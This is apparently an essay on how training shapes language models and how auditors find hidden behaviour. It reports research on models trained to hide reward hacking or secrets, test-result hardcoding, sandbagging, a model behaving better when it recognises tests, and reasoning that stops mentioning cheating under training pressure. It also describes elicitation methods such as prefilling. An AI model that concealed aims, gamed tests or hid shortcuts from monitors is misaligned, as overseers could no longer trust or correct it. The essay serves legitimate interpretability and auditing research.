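P(input | output) measures how well an output fits the cipher, and P(output) measures how common such text is. With an exact cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(output) should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates of fit are never perfect. In rot-13, for example, "chanted" and "changed" differ by one letter. Suppose the right word is "chanted", and the model puts the fit at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", but "changed" is 40 times as probable in that sentence. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model produces "changed". With perfect estimates of 1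 and 0, it would have produced "chanted" however rare the word was. GPT-4 made this mistake in a sentence about names that people "chanted for security reasons".

The published version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary news sentence, and 13 per cent when it was a string like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" It decoded at least half the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web, and under 3 per cent for every other shift. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in counting. GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when a list had 30 letters and 17 per cent when it had 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

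McCoy and colleagues also made a less obvious prediction, that the probability of the *input* would matter much less, because networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones. They expected exceptions on tasks that a model can do only if it has seen that particular input before. As predicted, the probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks, but a large effect when the models had to give the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

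These predictions depend on the training text at least as much as on the goal. The goal of predicting the next word implies nothing about the number 13 without the added fact that people write in rot-13. McCoy and colleagues also note that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how probable a text is, so the results do not single out next-word prediction. They also do not describe a mechanism. The model's mistakes could look as if it calculates P(output) even if it never does, and an engineer could not use the Bayesian argument to find which weights to alter to correct "changed" to "chanted".

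### Do reasoning models make the same mistakes?

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a natural test because OpenAI had also trained it by reinforcement learning to solve problems in steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

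In several pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 was almost equally accurate on both, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In one, every word in the list began with *i*, and o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. They also counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that o1 generated before answering. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

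They take both the improvement and the remaining pattern as support for their approach, since o1 was trained on both text prediction and reasoning. This makes the approach harder to refute, because one can credit text prediction if a model is sensitive to probability and reasoning training if it isn't. A sharper test would predict how much of the effect remains after a given amount of each kind of training.

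Later work has looked for the same sensitivity elsewhere. *CipherBank* (2025) tested reasoning and ordinary chat models and found that they generally decrypted familiar writing, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than text without familiar patterns. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets frontier models 80 problems in each of five programming languages that have at least 340 times fewer public code repositories than Python. These languages can express any algorithm that Python can. However, comparing them with Python isolates the effect of rarity less well than comparing rot-13 with rot-12, because a language such as Brainfuck is also more laborious to program in. A model could fail because the language is rare or because it is difficult to use.

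Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters instead of a message and measured the probability each model assigned to each of the 26 possible shifts. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, but all three models had clear preferences. One of Google's Gemma models strongly favoured a single shift, which may reflect the shift of 3 that Julius Caesar used, while a Llama model from Meta spread its probability more widely and towards higher shifts. All three models had learned to predict text, which gives a reason to expect preferences but does not explain why those preferences differ.

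### Mistakes need a standard

"Changed" is also a mistake by the standard of the training objective. A perfect predictor of text would output "chanted", because that is how a web page continues when it shows a rot-13 message and then its solution. But training reduces the *average* error over all text, and if one passage in a million contains a cipher, even a bad error there hardly affects the average. The mistake is therefore negligible for text prediction, even though it is a complete failure for somebody who wants the message decoded.

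Sometimes the two standards point in opposite directions. The rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.5, of wind at 0.4, of both at 0.3 and of at least one at 0.8. By the rules of probability, the first two minus the last two should equal 0, but here the result is −0.2. Each estimate might be reasonable alone, and they are wrong together only because of this rule. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's estimates broke the rule systematically, in much the same way that people's do. This is a defect in a model meant to forecast the weather, but a model meant to predict what people write may have to reproduce it.

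### Features, not bugs

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are responding to real patterns in the data rather than to meaningless noise. They call these patterns non-robust features, which predict the right label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

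In their best-known experiment, they altered each picture in an ordinary training set until a trained network put it in another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks badly mislabelled, with an apparently normal dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on this collection did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It could not have learned anything correct about cats from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations, which means that similar patterns occur in real pictures of cats.

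This would also explain why one altered picture often fools several networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that networks with different architectures and training sets can all learn the same patterns, because the patterns are useful. "Incomprehensible" may be slightly too strong, since people in one study could guess better than chance how computers would label most of the adversarial images they saw.

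A network that relies on patterns people cannot see can do well by its training objective, which is to label ordinary pictures correctly, but this reliance is a serious fault in a car that must recognise a stop sign even after somebody has tampered with it. The weights alone do not show whether it is a fault. A pattern that people recognise as ears and one that nobody can see may both raise the score for "cat", and calling only the first legitimate applies a human standard. Ilyas and colleagues therefore trace the problem to a mismatch between the notion of robustness that people specify and the geometry of the data.

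Mechanistic research could still show that the diagnosis is wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and a small alteration may activate the wrong ones. If this is the main cause, engineers should try to reduce the overlap, and changing which patterns the training data reward may not help much.

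### Why a good text model makes things up

Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. They compare generating statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Suppose there are V valid statements and E erroneous ones, and the training text contains only valid ones. A trained model gives every statement some probability, so one can use it as a judge that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds 1/E and otherwise rejects it. Test this judge on a mixture, half of it drawn from the same source as the training text and half picked at random from the errors. If the judge gets a share m of the mixture wrong, then the model generates errors at a rate of at least

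2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the source of the training text gives them. Training tends to keep δ small because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling that whole group's probability up or down.

The inequality follows from the two ways in which the judge can go wrong.

- It may accept errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so if the judge accepts 10 per cent of all errors, the model generates one of them at least 10 per cent of the time.
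- It may reject valid statements. Apart from the gap δ, the model gives the rejected group as much probability as the source does. The valid statements in that group have at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, so the rest of the probability must be on errors.

If 1,000 people each have 365 possible birthdays, there are 1,000 true statements (V) and 364,000 false ones (E), so V/E is about 0.003. If the judge is wrong about 20 per cent of the mixture and δ is 0.02, the model generates false birthdays at least 37.7 per cent of the time (2 × 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02 = 0.377). Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot judge one well if it was not in the training data.

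The argument that errors are unavoidable applies to models that match their training text reasonably well. A program that repeated a single true birthday forever would make no errors, but it would be a very poor model of the text, with δ close to 1. Kalai and colleagues stress that the argument does not depend on next-word prediction or on transformers.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but they also argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. Guessing is then better only when p is above 0.75, and the guess with a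 10 per cent chance loses 2.6 points on average. Making up a birthday is therefore a good strategy on the first test and a bad one on the second, even though the model, the question and the answer are the same.

Even the meaning of "hallucination" can depend on the standard. *Innovation* (2026) uses an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text might produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, while a false one in Wikipedia does not. That definition is convenient for proving theorems, but a patient asking about a medicine needs a different one.

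| Output | By the training objective | By the intended use |
|---|---|---|
| "Changed" for "chanted" | A small loss on a rare kind of text | The message is wrong |
| "Cat" for an altered dog | The network used a pattern that works on ordinary pictures | The picture is misclassified |
| An invented birthday | To be expected of a model that fits its text well | A false statement |
| A common myth, repeated | A good prediction if people often write it | A false statement |

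Inspecting the network might still reveal whether the model retrieved a stored birthday or produced a plausible one, but we would also need a fact about the person to establish that the date was false.

### Running past the coin

Reasoning from purpose becomes risky when we use what training rewarded to infer what the trained system is trying to do. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere in tests, the agents often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level, although anyone reasoning from the reward would have expected them to stop for it.

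During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same actions and the same 10 points, so the reward could not favour either. Suppose the designers had moved the coin in one level out of ten. An agent that always ran to the end and missed every moved coin would have averaged 9 points instead of 10, and that difference could have affected training. Consistent with this, agents in the experiments ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

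*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and added a case in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent later found coins anywhere in the level, although an agent that ran to the last fifth and only then looked for the coin would have scored just as well in training. What an agent learns therefore also depends on which of the equally rewarded strategies is easier for its network to learn, and neither the reward nor the game's purpose determines that.

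Whether an agent has made a mistake depends on what its designers wanted. The 2021 study also trained an agent to fetch a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem. This is a failure if the designers wanted lines, but the agent generalised correctly if they wanted yellow things.

### Is reward the target?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) disputes the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for instance, would have to prefer getting the reward without any pizza to eating pizza without the reward. The argument covers model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's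 tendencies to act without building a model of the consequences of its actions.

The arithmetic of these methods shows why the assumption is not automatic. Suppose the CoinRun agent chooses between moving right and jumping, and moves right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a number its weights produce. A simple policy-gradient rule changes s, after a move to the right, by

η × reward × (1 − p)

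where η is the learning rate. With s at 0, p is 0.5. If the move earns 10 points and η is 0.1, s rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. The 10 points have strengthened whatever made the agent move right, but the network never received the number 10 as an input, and it need not contain anything that represents points. In Turner's image, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the network.

This shows that a network can be good at earning reward without aiming at it. A network trained this way might still come to aim at reward, because an internal pattern that did so could earn a lot of it and grow stronger as a result. The argument is also weaker for methods other than those it was made for. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system trained by Q-learning, for example,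 picks the action with the highest estimated reward. But if it learned its estimates only on levels with the coin at the end, it could still attribute the 10 points to the wall beside the coin.

Language models that cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing the test answers directly into the code, are not necessarily pursuing the reward signal itself. They may cheat because similar shortcuts worked in training. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to give a model a choice between the shortcut and the reward.

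### Selection without a single goal

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offered a more careful way to reason from training in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a motivation as a pattern of thought that influences behaviour, and expect training to favour patterns that lead to behaviour that gets them selected. This resembles the selected-effect account of functions, but it concerns what a system will do next and does not depend on whether training gives anything a true purpose.

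The model leaves open several answers about what a system wants. A system that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests might want to write working code, or it might want the reward. It might also have an unrelated long-term goal and write good code because that keeps its motives safe from further training. If the tests are thorough, all three motives lead to the same code. But if the tests have holes, a system that wants reward can exploit them and score higher than one that wants working code, so careless testing shifts selection towards reward-seeking. A system that hated programming and wrote no code would score badly either way, so we can rule it out with some confidence.

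In CoinRun, the same reasoning rules out an agent that avoids coins but leaves both "get the coin" and "reach the end" as possible goals. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that this ambiguity matters because different motives can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different outcomes in use. It also concedes that the original account left out reflection. A capable system might think about its own aims and revise them, which would make the training record a poorer guide. Commenters on the original post raised a similar problem about systems that keep learning after release. Selection never stops for these systems, so any prediction of their motives has to specify a point in time.

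### "Just a next-token predictor"

The claim that language models are "just next-token predictors" rests on the same inference from how a model was trained to what it is. The claim is roughly true of a model's output and most of its training, but the word "just" implies that nothing else about the model helps explain what it does.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a product for displacing water because the company has not changed the formula to make it lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the function of language models has changed as Play-Doh's did, because companies train them further to answer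 questions, take an agreeable tone or write medical reports.

This is a good reply for present chatbots, but it doesn't apply to a model trained only on text prediction, which would remain a next-token predictor even if millions of people used it for advice. Philosophers who base functions on use plans or deployment would disagree about that case. The reply also doesn't show that the old function has stopped mattering. McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems", which sounds like WD-40. The results for o1 suggest that a product can acquire a new function and keep tendencies from the old one.

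Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the "just" view loses explanations. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only one can describe how to whisk an egg. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the view with the "gene's eye" theory of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. Critics of that theory replied that organisms copy genes, but whole organisms interact with their environment and succeed or fail in it. Likewise, a model produces its answer token by token, but explaining why the answer is coherent requires citing the network of associations the model has learned among many tokens.

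A defender could accept the baseball example and say that the two models predict different text. That answer is fair, but the defender can no longer say "just", because most of the explanation now comes from the training text. The comparison with genes is looser. Grzankowski and colleagues support it with a formal similarity between evolution and reinforcement learning, in which successful responses become more frequent. Text prediction, however, ordinarily uses supervised learning, with a known right answer for every token.

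In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that calling a language model a mere next-token predictor confuses levels. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but somebody doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander finds a closer parallel in predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. On this theory, if training makes a language model a mere predictor, learning makes a person one too.

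The main example is research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. It found that the model represents its position in the line on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares that position with the line's length by rotating such curves. Predicting a line break is literally a next-token task, but nobody could have inferred this mechanism from a description of the model as "just" predicting the next token.

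The parallel with the brain is the weaker part of the case, because predictive coding is a theory, not an established fact about all of the brain's learning. Alexander's argument does not depend on it, since the comparison with evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mechanism that never refers to it. The argument also does not establish that models think as people do, and Alexander allows that the algorithms differ and that some of the differences may be important.

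The comparison with evolution also supports the argument of McCoy and colleagues, who use it themselves. People don't think about survival when they reach for a doughnut, but the scarcity of fat among their ancestors helps to explain why they want one. Similarly, "next-token predictor" is a poor description of how a model places a line break, but it helps to explain why GPT-4 could count 30 letters more reliably than 29.

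## Which kind of description finds planted hidden behaviour?

To compare ways of investigating a network, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They can create one by training a language model to have a hidden property, such as a bias or a secret. Investigators who don't know the property then try to find it using different methods, and the researchers count how often each method succeeds.

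Samuel Marks and others ran an influential experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. A team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test, so later experiments mostly use language models as investigators.

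### Access and success

An investigator who can only talk to a model learns about its input-output function. Training data provides evidence about what training selected for, and activations provide the data for a mechanistic description. Researchers call a method black-box if it needs only inputs and outputs, and white-box if it reads or changes activations.

An investigator can also look for hidden behaviour by training the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses how quickly a model learns a behaviour as a sign of whether the behaviour was already there. The method's reliability depends heavily on what share of the parameters the investigator adjusts.

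In nearly all of these experiments, the investigator succeeds by stating the hidden behaviour, for example "it flatters its users", and needn't identify the parts that cause it. The experiments therefore measure whether looking inside a model helps someone reach a functional description, and a method could score well without explaining any mechanism.

### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but would not reveal it. A third answered personal questions as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

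The investigator was a smaller language model. Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for, showed it a response and the output of one tool, and allowed it five guesses for the encoded instruction and one for each of the other secrets.

The best methods were black-box. In prefilling, the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A related method has the model write the *user's* next message, because training in secrecy mostly shapes what it writes as the assistant. On prompts that asked for the secret directly, the investigator using these methods identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90 per cent of the time. Every method did badly on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

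Cywiński and colleagues also tried several white-box tools. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into words as if they came from the last layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations *a* as a sum of learned directions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, similar to those that Lindsey and colleagues used, and f is its strength. Training keeps most strengths at zero. Cywiński and colleagues ranked the features by

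average activation × log(1/density)

where density is the share of text on which a feature is active. A feature that is active on half of all text needs about ten times the activation of one that is active on a thousandth of it to get the same score. This keeps very common features from crowding out informative ones.

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder both improved the investigator's guesses, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, in which case the secret may not be in its activations. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original models, before they were trained to keep secrets, and found almost no benefit, so the tools were detecting the planted knowledge. The most flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues tested failed a similar control because they also matched untrained networks.

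### Fifty-six models

AuditBench covers a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 of them in copies of a Llama model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and favourable feedback reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

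The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten predictions, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
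| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of the user's messages, with many automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods, with prompts the investigator wrote | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
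| Honesty steering, which adds an "honest" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The investigator has ten guesses, which raises these rates. The rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour.

How much white-box tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. For models with the stronger training, which explicitly penalised admissions, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

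Some black-box methods worked well because they suited the way a model had been trained. Text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and could be prompted to write more such documents. Making a model write users' messages also worked on the one that favoured Anthropic's researchers, which no white-box tool had helped to expose. It wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

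### Where internal tools helped

White-box tools were most useful for suggesting what to ask. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and for criticism of government and so led the investigator to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with prefilling and automatically written prompts.

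Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering did harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri's black-box summaries plainly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

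Questioning a model is not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

In a better-known case, nobody had planted the property. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers did not need a complete mechanistic account, but before they could look for the direction, they needed the functional hypothesis that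 the model was behaving well because it had recognised a test.

### Do planted properties resemble ordinary ones?

Planting a property can make it unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word-game model almost entirely on its secret. This constantly biased its activations towards the secret, and white-box tools did far better than they should have. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, and the white-box tools' advantage shrank.

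Careless training can also damage a model in ways that make the tools look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 published models with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens revealed more about a quirk in models that had kept more of their original general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in a Llama model, towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. All 163 versions they audited showed their bias reliably. The investigator found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

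Their remedy for damaged models is to mix the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same but moved the model's medical accuracy and written reasoning back towards the original model's. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to count. Equally biased models can also differ in ways that affect an audit. When two models with the racial bias gave the same biased answer to the same question, an internal readout of the more accurate one included "minimal" and "minimizing" beside the patient's ethnicity, while the other's showed only the ethnicity. With the gender bias, however, the models' internals revealed *less* about the bias when the models had kept more of their ability to converse. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that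 preserving a model's abilities makes the tools work better.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, instead of planting a hidden behaviour themselves. The models often produced falsehoods about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, but occasionally answered correctly, so they had the relevant knowledge. The test used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts.

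Black-box methods again did well, though no method removed all the falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers by dropping the chat format, by showing a model examples of its own truthful answers on other subjects, or by training it on honest answers about unrelated matters. One prompt without the chat format quoted an evasive answer from a "Chinese AI" and then introduced a reply from an "Unbiased AI" for the model to complete.

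The censored models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false, almost as good as an uncensored model. A linear probe was about as accurate and took less compute to run. It classifies a response using a weighted sum of activations, so it is in effect one more threshold unit attached to the network.

Censorship is a more realistic test than a secret word because a developer trained it into a product. But the developer intended it, and the researchers knew which subjects to ask about. Neither would be true of a side effect of training, such as the CoinRun agents' tendency to run past the coin.

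### When written reasoning leaves out the shortcut

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and black-box investigators rely on it. In Wang and colleagues' medical experiment, the investigator's success without internal tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's reasoning mentioned the bias.

Such text can be wrong even if nobody has trained the model to conceal anything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one shows. Training can also make it less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating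 in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

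The Google result concerns shortcuts on tasks, but the same pressure could affect what a model writes about its aims. If training penalises a model for stating an aim, the model may stop stating it but still have it. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly penalised admissions, and the resulting models were harder to audit by almost every method. Their white-box tools did not make up for the missing admissions.

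### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Investigators use sparse autoencoders so that they don't have to decide in advance which features to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting prompts in which users wanted help with something harmful, including prompts that used unfamiliar tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025.

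The researchers expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training examples, and so to cope better with new tricks. But an ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit its training examples, and one that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

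The features did help to find mistakes in the data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in a bracket, and the team corrected this before running its comparison. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

Another problem is that an autoencoder can reproduce activations without finding the right features, because different sets of features can reproduce the same activations. Limiting how many features are active at once is meant to single out the right set. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the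 features.

Marks objected that the harmful-prompt task was a poor test of sparse autoencoders. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield a better classifier, because the test also depends on the assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts. This is a fair objection to the results for small sets of features, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave it the autoencoder's *whole* reconstruction of the activations. That result suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

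### How much understanding is enough?

After these results, the DeepMind team largely gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests where success would be real evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team regrets having measured sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, because nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. In his introduction to an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead, but the team allows that complete accounts might become possible with more time and investment.

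Critics worry about what this standard would exclude. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact are less likely to make such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that white-box methods must compete with black-box methods despite having extra overhead, so research survives by passing that comparison, whether or not it has produced understanding.

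*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites practical successes, such as a 2013 method for inspecting image classifiers that led to a record-setting classifier. These successes support studying the insides of networks, but they came from partial understanding, so they don't show that complete accounts are worth pursuing.

Marks, who defends interpretability, doubts that exhaustive accounts would be worth much more than approximate ones. He thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where no available data can distinguish between two internal processes. For example, a model might give the answer it has computed to be right, or the answer people believe is right. If people are right in every test, both processes give the same answers, and only examining the model's internals could reveal which one it uses. One reply questioned whether such cases would be common,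 since researchers could put the same effort into collecting examples where people are wrong.

A complete account of a model could in principle show that it has no hidden behaviour. A partial method that finds nothing cannot show this, because it may have missed something. In AuditBench, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs even with the most successful tool. Somebody would still have to recognise the behaviour in a complete account, though, and the investigator who saw the programming feature did not recognise that the model cheats on programming tests.

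## Is one kind of explanation more basic than the other?

An auditor who reports that a model flatters its users has given a functional description, even if she discovered the flattery by reading the model's activations. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a description is an explanation by itself or only becomes one when someone adds the parts that produce the behavior. They first had this argument about the brain, where psychologists describe abilities, such as remembering a telephone number, and neuroscientists describe cells and their connections. It is unclear which account, if either, is more fundamental.

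### Sketches of mechanisms

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms that omit some of the structure. Suppose a psychologist explains mental arithmetic by saying that people store the digits, multiply them one at a time and carry. Her explanation doesn't say how the brain does this, but it would be false if nothing in the brain stored digits, so it already makes a claim about the mechanism. Once neuroscientists fill in the missing structure, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini's Brains Blog post about the paper, concludes that psychology is not distinct from neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

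Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this approach to deep networks. Researchers break a capacity into simpler ones (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation), and may then rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned (recomposition). For example, they might break face recognition into detecting eyes, ears and noses, and look for units that respond to each. One of Rabiza's cases is an OpenAI study of a curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier. The researchers worked out an algorithm from the circuit and set out to rebuild the circuit from scratch in a new network. This is a demanding test because it requires an explanation precise enough to set the weights.

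One objection is that psychology and neuroscience may not fit together so neatly. *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* points out that their models use different basic concepts, account for different experimental results and are tested in different ways. A single box in a psychologist's diagram might correspond to activity all over the brain. Mechanists can reply that a part need not be compact, and Rabiza accepts patterns spread across many units as components. But the thesis becomes weaker if any pattern at all can be a part, because then every true functional analysis describes some mechanism, and hardly anyone would disagree.

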